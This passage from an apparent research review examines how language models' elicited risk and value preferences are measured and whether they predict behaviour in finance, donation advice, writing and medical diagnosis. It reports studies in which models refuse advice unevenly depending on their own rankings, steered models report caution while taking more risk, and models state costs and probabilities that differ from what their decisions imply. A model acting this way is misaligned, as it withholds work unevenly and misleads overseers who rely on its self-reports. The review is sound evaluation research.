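Buchanan and Foster's estimates imply that none of their twelve models is indifferent between A and B on this menu. Under their formula, which also counts the square of the return as risk, a model would be indifferent at a β of about 0.017. Their most risk-averse model, Ministral 3, has a β of 0.0114, so all twelve should prefer B. But the estimates imply a logit gap of about 7.6 for Gemma 4 and only 0.2 for Ministral, even though Ministral values B above A by the equivalent of 2.2 percentage points of return. A model can therefore behave as if two options were nearly tied either because it values them about equally or because money has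 little effect on its logits.

There is good evidence that near ties make financial answers less stable. In the open-weight models that Buchanan and Foster tested, position decided many choices between equally valued portfolios, but none in which one portfolio was better in both respects. The models and wording were the same, so the closeness of the options is the likely cause. Buchanan and Foster also say that the instability is observable only near indifference. That may be true of choices between two portfolios, but not of prices. The models that Ford and colleagues tested contradicted themselves when pricing flights in dollars, and naming a price doesn't involve choosing between near equals.

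This mechanism should appear whenever options are almost equally attractive, including in choices between hotel rooms and in moral dilemmas. It would make financial choices less consistent than others only if such close choices were more common in finance. Market pricing could make them more common, because the price of an unattractive investment falls until somebody wants it, leaving few obviously bad choices. But prices make investments similarly attractive to the investors who trade them, and a model with a very different attitude to risk could still find most of those choices easy.

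Researchers could test whether near ties explain the inconsistency by comparing investment and treatment choices with equal logit gaps. If a model still reversed its investment choices more often, near ties could not be the reason.

### Questions that leave out the client

Investment questions often omit facts that a human adviser would ask for first. The same two portfolios show why these facts matter. Suppose each year's return is an independent draw from a bell curve, and ignore compounding.

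| Chance of being down more than 10% | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 6.7% | 13.6% |
| After ten years | 2.9% | 2.0% |

A client who mainly wants to avoid such a loss should prefer A if she needs the money next year, and B if she can wait ten years. If the question doesn't say when she needs the money or how much she can afford to lose, it has no correct answer, and the model's choice depends on its default attitude to risk.

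Missing facts about a client make a model inconsistent only if its assumptions about the client change with the phrasing. For example, "annual portfolio" might suggest someone who needs the money in a year, and "retirement savings" someone who can wait thirty years. A model that always assumed the client could wait ten years would answer the same way every time.

This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has isolated it, and the closest results are mixed. When Reusens and colleagues described a student on a tight budget, Gemini's choices of hotel room became perfectly consistent. But when Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave a small Qwen model an investor's deadline, its answers began to depend on the order of the options.

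A description of a client's priorities may also be too imprecise to fix a trade-off. Abels and colleagues told models in words how much to care about money, equality and the environment, then used the models' play in a set of games to estimate the weight they gave to each. Some instructions gave money a third of the total weight and others gave it half, but the average estimates for the two groups were almost the same, at 0.47 and 0.48. The comparison is rough because the instructions in each group also differed in other respects.

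To test directly whether missing information causes the inconsistency, researchers could add a client's goals, time horizon and tolerable loss to the same portfolio menus, then reorder and reword the menus. If the model's answers still changed as often as before, missing information would not be the cause.

Questions outside finance can also leave out what the person wants. Whether a patient should accept a risky operation, for example, depends on what she wants from her remaining years. Triage has an agreed aim, which is to treat the most urgent cases first. If a model is less consistent about investments than about triage, the reason may therefore be the lack of an agreed aim rather than a difference between finance and medicine.

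### Odds given in words

Advisers often describe a risk as "likely" or "doubtful" instead of giving a percentage. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's attitude to risk stays the same when words replace numbers.

They measured attitudes with prospect theory, an account of how people choose between gambles by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It values an amount of money x as

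v(x) = x^s for gains, and v(x) = −λ · (−x)^s for losses

The exponent s controls how quickly extra money loses its value. Losses weigh more than equal gains if λ is above 1. The theory also turns each probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight. If it is above 1, they get too little.

The models first chose one gamble from each of 35 pairs with numerical odds, 256 times per pair. The pairs came from a 2010 experiment with people. Next, the models chose between a stated chance of winning $100 and a chance described by one of 14 expressions, such as "likely". Mistral 7B was evenly split between "likely" and a 57.5% chance, so the researchers took "likely" to mean 57.5% for that model. Finally, they put the expressions into the original gambles and measured the models' attitudes again.

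Only five open-weight models from 2024, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, completed the whole experiment. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not take part in the final step, so the study can't show whether words change their attitudes. The table compares the original gambles with a version that used words in both options. The researchers count a fit as acceptable if the predicted choice probabilities are off by no more than 0.20 on average and the theory improves enough on random guessing.

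| Model | λ, numbers | λ, words | γ, numbers | γ, words | Acceptable fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 1.48 | Words only |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 1.33 | Both |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 0.99 | Numbers only |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.91 | 2.53 | 0.90 | 1.74 | Words only |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.21 | 1.82 | 0.87 | 0.66 | Numbers only |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models' revealed preferences change when the same uncertainty is presented in a different form. The estimates did change, but only Mistral had an acceptable fit in both forms. For each of the other four models, at least one set of estimates describes its choices poorly. The values of 0.01 and 4.00 are also at the limits of the fitting procedure, so they don't reliably measure how a model weighs losses.

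The odds also changed somewhat when the gambles were put into words. The researchers matched the original odds only roughly with pairs of expressions, then rescaled each pair's probabilities to add up to 100%. For odds of 10% and 90%, this gave 22% and 78% for Mistral, 26% and 74% for Llama, and 32% and 68% for Qwen2.5 32B. One gamble that paid $1,700 with a probability of 10% and $5 otherwise was worth $174.50 on average, but at Mistral's 22% it is worth about $384. The second set of estimates uses the rescaled probabilities, which would correct for this if prospect theory described the models well. Since it often doesn't, some of the movement may come from the change in the odds rather than the change to words.

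The inferred meanings are doubtful too. Qwen2.5 7B treated "likely" as worth less than a 5% chance and "unlikely" as worth a 20% chance. It may have been avoiding some of the vague options rather than misunderstanding the words so badly. The method can't distinguish such avoidance from reading a word as a low probability.

The claim that verbal odds make financial choices less consistent than others is a conjecture, and not a very promising one. It can't explain the inconsistencies in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio menus, which gave every return and risk as a number. Vague odds also occur outside finance, as when doctors tell patients that a side effect is "unlikely". Wang and colleagues say their conclusions apply only to gambles over money and not to medical diagnosis. Putting the same expressions into financial and medical choices would test the conjecture. Equal shifts in the answers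 would mean that the wording matters regardless of domain.

### Copying people without their reasons

Language models learn from text in which people describe their financial habits, including bad ones, and they may reproduce a habit without the reason for it. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested a version of this idea with two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. The researchers told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B that the currencies had equal value, but that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas, and so on. In half the runs, they swapped the currencies. The model then chose between a sure amount of one currency and a coin flip that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas.

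When the sure amount was 10, both options were worth the same, so copying people cost nothing, and the popular currency swayed the choice in 37.5% of runs. When the sure amount was 5, copying meant giving up half the expected value, and the figure fell to 17.0%.

In a second version, the models read that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would make that choice if the currencies were equal, so it doesn't show that people like Tenits better. The models still favoured Tenits by about as much as before, and in its written answers GPT-4o always inferred that people preferred them. Yechiam and Tarabeih call this illogical. But the models also read that people tend to treat the currencies differently, and a human reader might draw the same conclusion from that.

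In another experiment, the models chose whether to accept coin tosses that would either win $6 or lose between $2 and $7, after reading how people had supposedly answered. Both models were more cautious after reading about cautious people than after reading about bold people, and whether a report covered 10,583 people or 43 made almost no difference.

A report of what others do affected GPT-4o more when the possible loss was $5 than when it was $6, even though caution costs nothing on average at $6. Qwen showed a similar pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant. With no report to copy, GPT-4o weighed losses about 9% more heavily than gains, so it was nearly indifferent at a loss of about $5.50. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that copying is strongest near the point where the model is indifferent. If they are right, imitation and near ties are parts of one explanation, in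 which a report of what others do changes the model's choice mostly when the options are close.

The researchers also gave the models scientific abstracts on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. GPT-4o weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, and 1.04 times after one that reported almost none. Yechiam and Tarabeih find this paradoxical because the abstracts describe loss aversion as a bias. However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, so GPT-4o may have been following instructions.

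These experiments suggest one way financial answers could become inconsistent. Text about investments is full of reports on what others are buying, and a model that follows whichever report is in its prompt will change its advice as the reports change. A stronger version of this explanation is that models learned many conflicting habits in training, and small changes of wording bring out different ones. This would fit the mixtures of rankings that Chawla and colleagues proposed. But Yechiam and Tarabeih put the habits in the prompt, so their results don't show what models learned in training. Training can also shift all of a model's answers in the same direction, as when ethical fine-tuning made Mistral 7B more cautious, but this changes the model's attitude to risk without making it less consistent.

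All of these experiments involved money, and both models are old. Models might imitate nurses when doing triage as much as they imitate other investors when choosing a portfolio. If so, imitation would be a general weakness and would not explain why financial choices are less consistent than others. The explanation would also fail if newer models gave the same investment advice regardless of what the prompt said about other investors.

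### Errors that look like preferences

A language model could also have a stable preference but apply it inconsistently. Economists face the same difficulty with people. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) points out that when choices are partly random, nobody can test a requirement such as independence without a model of the randomness. A random utility model keeps the utilities fixed and varies only the noise. In other models, the utility function changes from one choice to the next. Both kinds of model can produce inconsistent choices, but the preference is unstable only if the utility function changes.

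Abels and colleagues estimate preferences and errors together from games. Besides the common fund and the shared resource described earlier, they use a game in which players contribute to avert a shared loss. A language model plays each game with a scripted partner whose rule it knows. Its utility is a weighted sum of its own money, its partner's money, the gap between the two and an environmental outcome. With n possible actions, the probability of action i is

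P(i) = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · F(i) + ω · S(i)] + ε/n

F(i) is the probability that a player who plans to the end of the game picks action i, and S(i) is that probability for a player who looks only one step ahead. ω is the share of short-sighted choices, and ε is the share of lapses, in which the player picks an action at random. Three other parameters control how closely choices follow utility, how much later rounds count, and how strongly the player tends to repeat its last action.

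Abels and colleagues can tell these flaws apart only by varying the situation. For example, a low contribution in a five-round game could come from selfishness or short-sightedness. In a one-round game there is nothing to plan for, so a generous but short-sighted player still contributes and a selfish one doesn't. Similarly, imprecision mostly affects choices when the options are almost equally good, but a lapse is just as likely when one option is far better. If a player lapses in 10% of its choices between two options, it picks the worse one at least 5% of the time, however large the gap. The researchers therefore used 500 scenarios per game, lasting one to five rounds, and ran 100 of them ten times.

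For Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, estimating preferences and flaws together predicted new choices better than assuming that the models planned perfectly and almost never erred. Estimates from one game also usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model followed its instructions perfectly. They did worse in a few cases, mostly when predicting Qwen's use of the shared resource.

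This success doesn't show that the method separates preferences from errors correctly. Abels and colleagues transferred both sets of estimates together, so the predictions could be good even if the method counted some short-sightedness as selfishness. They acknowledge that estimating the two jointly doesn't establish a unique way to separate them.

It is also unknown whether the results carry over to investments, because none of the games is an investment task. The utility function has no term for risk aversion, which is the preference that matters most in a portfolio. One could substitute Buchanan and Foster's formula for the value V of a portfolio. A single question has no later rounds and no previous action, so most of the flaws would drop out:

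P(A) = (1 − ε) / (1 + exp(−κ · (V(A) − V(B)))) + ε/2

Buchanan and Foster already estimate κ, the strength of a language model's response to money, so only lapses would have to be added. The statistical model would still need a term for position, and it would need data from several wordings because Abels and colleagues described each game in only one way.

Planning errors and lapses could occur in any domain. Financial choices may produce more errors because they require more arithmetic, but this too is a conjecture, and working out a drug dose also requires arithmetic. Researchers can test whether errors explain the inconsistency by estimating a language model's risk aversion under different wordings, with a statistical model that allows for errors. If the estimate stays the same, the inconsistency was error. If it changes, either the preference itself depends on the wording or the statistical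 model omits some kinds of error.

The estimated risk aversion of Llama 3.1 8B almost disappeared when Buchanan and Foster presented the portfolios as a compact list. Random lapses can't explain the change, because the estimates for both layouts were calculated from logits, which contain no random draws. The change was therefore a systematic effect of the layout.

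## Do elicited preferences predict what a model goes on to do?

Elicited preferences predict a model's advice well when the advice concerns the same options. They barely predict how well the model does its work, and a model's description of its own risk tolerance is a poor predictor of the risks it takes.

### What a fair test requires

A model might rank ten charities in the same order every time a researcher asks, and still do equally good work for all ten. Repeating or rewording the question can't rule this out, because it only produces more stated preferences. Even Mahajan and colleagues, who compared stated values with responses to dilemmas, only asked models what they would do.

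A fair test measures the preferences first, then observes the model in a different task that doesn't mention them. The task should take place in a new conversation. Otherwise the model may act in line with its earlier answers just because they are still in the prompt.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, measured how much this matters. They gave 11 models a questionnaire about their intentions in a particular task, then the task itself, either in the same conversation or in a separate one. In one task, a card game, turning over more cards meant taking more risk, and the questionnaire asked whether the model intended to turn them over carefully. The first two columns of figures give the average correlation between questionnaire answers and behaviour, and the last gives the correlation between a model's behaviour in the two set-ups.

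| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Behaviour across set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between questionnaire answers and behaviour disappeared when the two were tested in separate conversations. The models' answers stayed fairly similar, but their behaviour changed completely when the questionnaire wasn't in the same conversation, so the questionnaire had probably influenced it. For implicit bias, the link was stable but negative. When a model reported a stronger intention to avoid bias, it tended to give more stereotyped answers.

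Elicited risk preferences predicted behaviour only weakly in both set-ups. A correlation of 0.12 means the questionnaire accounts for less than 2% of the variation in behaviour. In people, stated intentions typically correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

These correlations compare runs of the same model under different settings, such as temperature and system prompt. If a model took about the same risk under every setting, its questionnaire answers would have almost no variation to predict. The correlation could therefore be low even if a questionnaire can distinguish models that take more risk from models that take less.

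Broad personality questionnaires predicted behaviour less well than questions about the specific behaviour. Even within the same conversation, their best average correlations with honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking were only 0.06 to 0.07. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) had already found weak or absent links between self-reported traits and both sycophancy and risk-taking. When the specific questions were asked in a separate conversation from the behaviour, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive link overall.

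### Advice and refusals

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured preferences and behaviour in separate queries. The researchers, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested five unnamed frontier models. The models chose between 72 entities that could receive donations, in all 2,556 possible pairs, and also ranked 36 of them directly. The ranking from the pairwise choices and the direct ranking had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 in every model.

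The table shows how these preferences correlated with what the models did later. A positive figure means that the model treated preferred entities more favourably.

| Later behaviour | Correlation with preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Advising a user how to divide $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing less often to give donation advice | 0.57 to 0.83 |
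| Answering reading questions correctly | 0.55 and 0.64 in two models, −0.24 in one, no clear link in two |
| Refusing reading questions less often | 0.69 in one model, −0.54 in one, no clear link in one (two never refused) |

The link between preferences and advice is very strong, but the two questions are very similar. The models' advice on pairs agreed with their preferences slightly better than their direct rankings did, so they seem to treat "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" as almost the same question. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which Slama and colleagues note may have signaled that the models could use their own preferences. The result still matters because users may receive advice based on a ranking they know nothing about.

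Refusals are a harder test because the researchers counted how many attempts it took to get a usable answer, rather than asking the models how willing they were to discuss each entity. All five models needed more attempts for entities they liked less. Three models also gave different reasons for refusing. They called the donation a personal decision in 51–61% of refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of entities, compared with 96–99% for the most-preferred quarter. They appealed to neutrality in 27–30% of refusals for the least-preferred quarter and 1–2% for the most-preferred.

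Preferences may not have caused this pattern. If controversial organisations rank low, and training also teaches models to stay neutral about them, controversy could explain both the rankings and the refusals. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that they show correlations rather than causes.

### Accuracy on tasks

In the reading task, the model answered yes-or-no questions about passages. The prompt said that the user was in a competition and that correct answers would lead to a donation to a named entity. Two models did slightly better when the donation went to an entity they preferred. The model with the correlation of 0.64 scored 88.9% for its least-preferred entities and 89.5% for its most-preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation is high because accuracy rose fairly regularly with preference, even though the total increase was very small.

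A third model tended to be less accurate for entities it preferred, and it refused more often when they stood to benefit, the opposite of what its preferences alone would predict.

Slama and colleagues also gave the models longer tasks that required tools such as web search, using each model's five most-preferred and five least-preferred entities. They found no significant difference in success between the two groups on 53 general tasks or 16 computer security tasks. This rules out only large effects. If half the runs succeeded and the runs were independent, the experiment could have reliably detected a difference of at least about 5 percentage points on the general tasks and 10 on the security tasks. It could easily have missed an effect as small as the one on reading questions, which was less than 1 point.

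The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful may create a strong pressure to do well regardless of who benefits. They also suggest that the preferences may be shallow associations, strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but too weak to change performance. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Writing for a preferred cause

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work when success would bring about something they prefer. They first ran the replication of Mazeika and colleagues' experiment mentioned earlier, using seven models. Its average accuracy of 0.944 covers four kinds of outcome:

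| Kind of outcome | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Saving people of a given religion | 0.986 |
| Saving animals of a given species | 0.937 |
| Saving people of a given country | 0.934 |
| Political policies | 0.921 |

Some of these choices were easy to predict because the first three kinds of outcome varied in how many were saved, and the fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with that number. A choice between saving 1,000 Buddhists and one Hindu is a weak test of whether a model has a detailed ranking. Policies have no such number, which may be one reason predictions about them were the least accurate.

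The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the outcome, which came from the top third of that model's ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes.

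Excluding ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the 8,400 comparisons, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference.

More than half of the comparisons were ties, so the judges could have missed subtle differences. But a large effect is unlikely, because the top of the 95% confidence interval is 53.6%, which would give the preferred side a net advantage of about 3 wins in every 100 comparisons, counting ties.

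### Could the models have written any better?

If the models were already writing as well as they could, no incentive could have improved their work. Zhou and Ackerman tested this possibility by changing other parts of the prompt. The table shows the share of comparisons that the first side won, excluding ties.

| Comparison | First side won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
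| Plea for maximum effort against the same prompt without it | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |
| Preferred outcome against the prompt without the plea | 48.6% |

The plea for effort improved the writing, so the models had not reached their limit without it. Prompts with a preferred outcome produced texts no better than the prompt without the plea, so those texts had room for improvement too.

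The plea may have changed the models' style rather than their effort. It made the incident reports 66 words longer on average, for instance, and the judges tended to favour longer texts. A preferred outcome added fewer than two words. But even if the plea changed only style, the judges' ratings could still go up, so the ceiling objection still fails.

It is less clear whether elicited preferences predict performance on tests with objectively correct answers. On a set of programming problems, the models solved 57.7% with a preferred outcome as the incentive, 59.5% with a dispreferred one and 57.3% with none. The models may have been unable to solve the problems they failed, regardless of effort, so scores below 60% don't necessarily mean they could have done better.

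The models might also have ignored the promised outcomes, either because the competition seemed artificial or because the prompt told them to focus solely on the writing topic. The harmful outcomes weaken this explanation, because they appeared in the same kind of prompt and made the writing worse, even after the researchers removed refusals. But models may pay more attention to harmful content than to an ordinary good cause, because the researchers deliberately chose harmful outcomes that training had probably taught the models to avoid.

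Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't act as incentives. This conclusion is well supported for the writing tasks, but the preferences may still be meaningful. A translator who prefers one charity to another may translate equally well for both, and she may choose her favourite when asked where to send the fee.

### Self-reported and actual risk-taking

How a model describes its attitude to risk and how much risk it takes may also depend on different processes inside it. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* tested this in four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity. The researchers applied the same patterns while the model filled in questionnaires and while it played two games: the card game described earlier and one about how far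 to pump up a balloon without bursting it.

If one disposition controlled both how a model describes itself and how it acts, the same pattern should make it describe itself as bolder and take more risks. The effect depended on where the pattern came from. A "clear effect" here means one far larger than random patterns produced.

| Source of the pattern | Clear effect on self-report | Clear effect on behaviour |
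|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking people and personality profiles | 31 of 40 tests | 0 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | Weak and inconsistent | 16 of 16 tests |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 24 of 32 tests | 11 of 16 tests |

The instructions seem to be an exception, but only 32% of their effect on behaviour remained after the researchers removed cues such as words for large quantities. Behaviour in one game was also a poor guide to behaviour in the other, where patterns taken from a model's choices in the first game had only 7% of their original effect.

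The researchers combined two patterns to move self-report and behaviour in opposite directions, and succeeded in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. A steered model could therefore report more caution while taking more risk, and an auditor who relied on its self-report would miss the change.

These results show that a model's elicited preferences can differ from its later choices, but not how often they do in ordinary use, when nobody alters the model's internal activity. Training can also connect the two. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on risky choices led models to describe themselves as risk-seeking. The games measured single decisions, so a model that manages a portfolio for months could behave differently.

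### Stated probabilities and decisions

A model's decision to take a risk depends on both its preferences and how likely it thinks a bad result is. Sun and colleagues estimated models' attitudes to risk from the models' own risk ratings, which works only if models act on the risks they report. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in medical diagnosis. In one conversation, a model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it saw the same information and chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

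Their main test checks whether a model's decisions add information about who is ill beyond its stated probabilities. They shouldn't if the stated probability contains everything about the illness that the decision draws on. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of illness, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses 20 of the 100. If 12 of those 20 are ill (60%) but only 18 of the other 80 are (22.5%), the model's decisions reflect something that its stated probability left out. The test requires no assumption about how bad a missed diagnosis is.

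Yamin and colleagues ran the test on four models or settings and four conditions (heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children). All 16 combinations failed. To measure how much the stated probability left out, they predicted illness from it alone, then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

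A small failure could come from rounding. If a model reports 30% for every patient between 25% and 35%, its decisions can still reflect differences within that range. A failure therefore doesn't show that a model is hiding what it believes. Passing the test wouldn't prove honesty either, because a model could misreport its beliefs and adjust its decisions to match.

The researchers also checked whether decisions shifted consistently as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Six others were compatible with a weaker requirement, which allows decisions to stay the same as the probability rises, but Llama's decisions about fever violated even that. Stated probabilities are therefore useful but incomplete evidence about what a model will decide, and they don't show how it weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

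### Using a preference test on a deployed agent

A preference test is most useful when the agent's job is to choose between options like those in the test, as in donation advice. Choosing tasks may be another such job, since *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found stable preferences in 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they picked. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative. An agent that plans its own work might therefore avoid tedious checks, though the experiment didn't test agents in real jobs.

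By the same reasoning, a model that prefers safer portfolios on a menu will probably recommend safer portfolios to a client who asks a similar question. None of these experiments tested that, and rewording the menu changed some models' measured risk aversion substantially. A firm should therefore run the test with the questions its clients ask. It should also count refusals separately for each type of client or investment, because an average refusal rate would hide the kind of pattern Slama and colleagues found.

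When the agent's job is to produce something, such as a report or a piece of software, the firm needs to measure the quality of the work directly. The agent's preferences, whether worrying or acceptable, don't show whether it will do worse work for causes it ranks low. To judge how the agent handles risk, the firm needs a record of its decisions in realistic cases, not just its statement that it is cautious. Even then, a record of one kind of decision may not predict another kind.

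The two kinds of evidence can be connected by expressing them in the same units. Abels and colleagues designed a comparison in which models complete ten established choice tests and also play the games described earlier. Researchers can then fit the same utility function to both and check whether, for example, a model that gives up money for equality in a questionnaire gives up a similar amount when it plays.

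An agent that does good work may not give neutral advice. It could research two funds with equal care and still recommend the one it already ranked higher.

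## Can a model report the trade-off it uses, or adopt one it is given?

Language models describe their own trade-offs poorly. When a prompt specifies a trade-off, they usually move towards it but often don't match it. Training makes small models much better at applying a given trade-off, though the improvement is smaller when a question presents the trade-off in an unfamiliar way.

The most direct evidence comes from medical diagnosis. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated how models weigh a missed illness against a false alarm. They tested GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical conditions, the same models and conditions as in their earlier test of stated probabilities.

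### From costs to decisions

Suppose a doctor can declare a patient ill, declare her healthy or defer the decision. The penalty is 5 for a missed illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a deferral. If the probability of illness is p, the expected penalty is 5p for declaring her healthy and 1 − p for declaring her ill, while the penalty for deferring is always 0.5.

| Probability of illness | Declare healthy | Declare ill | Defer | Cheapest |
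|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.5 | Declare healthy |
| 30% | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Defer |
| 70% | 3.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Declare ill |

Declaring her healthy has the lowest expected loss when 5p is below 0.5, which means p is below 0.1. Declaring her ill has the lowest expected loss when 1 − p is below 0.5, which means p is above 0.5. The doctor should defer when p is between 0.1 and 0.5.

A researcher can also reason backwards from the thresholds to the costs. If a chooser stops declaring patients healthy at a probability of L and starts declaring them ill at U, then

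cost of deferral / cost of false alarm = 1 − U

cost of missed illness / cost of false alarm = (1 − U) / L

Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 give the correct ratios, 0.5 and 5. The thresholds determine only ratios, because doubling all three costs would not change any decision.

### Why a decision alone can't identify the costs

Suppose a model declares a patient healthy. It may assign her a 5% chance of being ill and use the costs above. Or it may assign her a 30% chance of being ill but give a missed illness and a false alarm the same cost of 1. Declaring her healthy then has an expected cost of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for deferring and 0.7 for declaring her ill. The decision is the same in both cases, even though the cost of a missed illness is five times as high in the first.

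Yamin and colleagues therefore asked for the probability and the decision separately, as in their earlier test. Even with both, a single case only limits what the trade-off could be. A model that declares a patient healthy at a 5% probability of illness must treat a missed illness as less than 20 times as bad as a deferral and less than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers needed decisions about many patients with different probabilities to narrow this down.

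Models don't switch decisions exactly at a threshold, so the researchers fitted a random utility model. If C(a) is the expected cost of decision a, the model makes that decision with probability

P(a) = exp(−C(a)) / Σ exp(−C(b))

where the sum covers all three decisions. With costs of 5, 1 and 0.5, a model that gives a patient a 30% chance of illness defers 46% of the time, declares her ill 37% of the time and declares her healthy 17% of the time. If all the costs are ten times larger, it defers 88% of the time. The ratios therefore describe the trade-off, and the overall size of the costs describes how reliably the model follows it.

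The estimates depend on the probabilities that models report. When the researchers added random errors that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the estimated ratios for ordinary decisions typically changed by 2.5% at most. Systematic errors could distort the ratios more. Suppose a model reports 10% when it acts on 20%, but reports 50% accurately. A researcher would calculate that it treats a missed illness as five times as bad as a false alarm, when the true ratio is 2.5. This is a concern because, in the group's earlier test, the models' decisions always contained information about who was ill that their reported probabilities left out.

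### How well the estimated costs describe the decisions

Yamin and colleagues measured consistency by counting how often a model made the decision with the lowest expected cost, given a probability and a set of costs. The table shows the percentage of matching decisions, averaged over the four conditions. For the last four columns, they estimated the costs from the model's decisions under that prompt.

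| Model | Costs it reports in general | Costs it reports for the patient | Ordinary prompt | Own probability shown | True probability shown | Costs specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 28.0 | 82.2 | 86.9 | 89.8 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 57.9 | 74.6 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 77.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 85.0 | 90.6 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 32.4 | 73.1 | 94.5 | 98.8 | 73.7 |

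With an ordinary prompt, the estimated costs account for 61% to 82% of decisions. The costs that the models report account for fewer, though the difference is tiny for Llama when it reports costs for the particular patient. The comparison favours the estimates because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions used for scoring.

A model can also score high simply by deferring on every patient, because a deferral cost of zero then accounts for all its decisions. The researchers report that models almost always deferred in some of the ordinary tasks. This may explain GPT-5's results on the diabetes task with minimal reasoning, where the estimated costs matched 98.6% of its decisions and its reported costs matched none. We would expect those figures from a model that deferred on nearly every patient but reported costs under which it should never defer. When the prompt included the model's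 own probability, the estimated costs matched only 72% of its decisions, although a clearer question would normally make decisions more consistent.

GPT-5's perfect score with high reasoning is easier to interpret. The prompt gave the probability, so the model only had to compare that number with a threshold. It was much less consistent when it had to work from the clinical description alone.

Showing a probability also made the models defer less, which raised the estimated cost of deferral. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to making the uncertainty explicit. But the prompts also ended with different sample answers, included to show the format. The sample answer was that the model could not decide in the ordinary prompt, and that it could in the prompts that gave a probability. Some of the change may therefore come from models copying the sample.

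### What models say their costs are

Every model reported a higher cost for a missed illness, relative to a false alarm, than its decisions implied. GPT-5 also overstated the relative cost of deferral, at both levels of reasoning. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model reports a cost of 10 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral, but its decisions imply costs of 3 and 0.5. A hospital that relied on the reported costs would expect the model to declare patients healthy only when their chance of illness was below 5%, but the model would actually do so up to about 17%.

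Yamin and colleagues describe this as a failure to report the costs that models use. But their prompt asked what the relative costs "should be" for someone designing a system to support diagnosis. A model could recommend one set of costs and use another without misreporting its own behaviour, as a doctor might recommend more caution than she practises. The gap would still mislead a hospital, but it isn't clear evidence that models can't describe their own behaviour.

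The two questions also described deferral differently. The question about costs presented it as sending the patient for further testing. The ordinary decision prompt asked only whether the model could make a decision, so a model that answered "No" may have meant that it lacked information, without considering the cost of another test.

### Telling a model which costs to use

In another version of the task, the prompt specified all three costs. The researchers then re-estimated the costs from the new decisions and measured, in doublings, how far they had moved towards the specified ones. If a model's ordinary decisions imply a ratio of 2 and the prompt specifies 8, a new ratio of 4 is halfway there, because it is one doubling out of two. A ratio of 16 overshoots by half the original distance.

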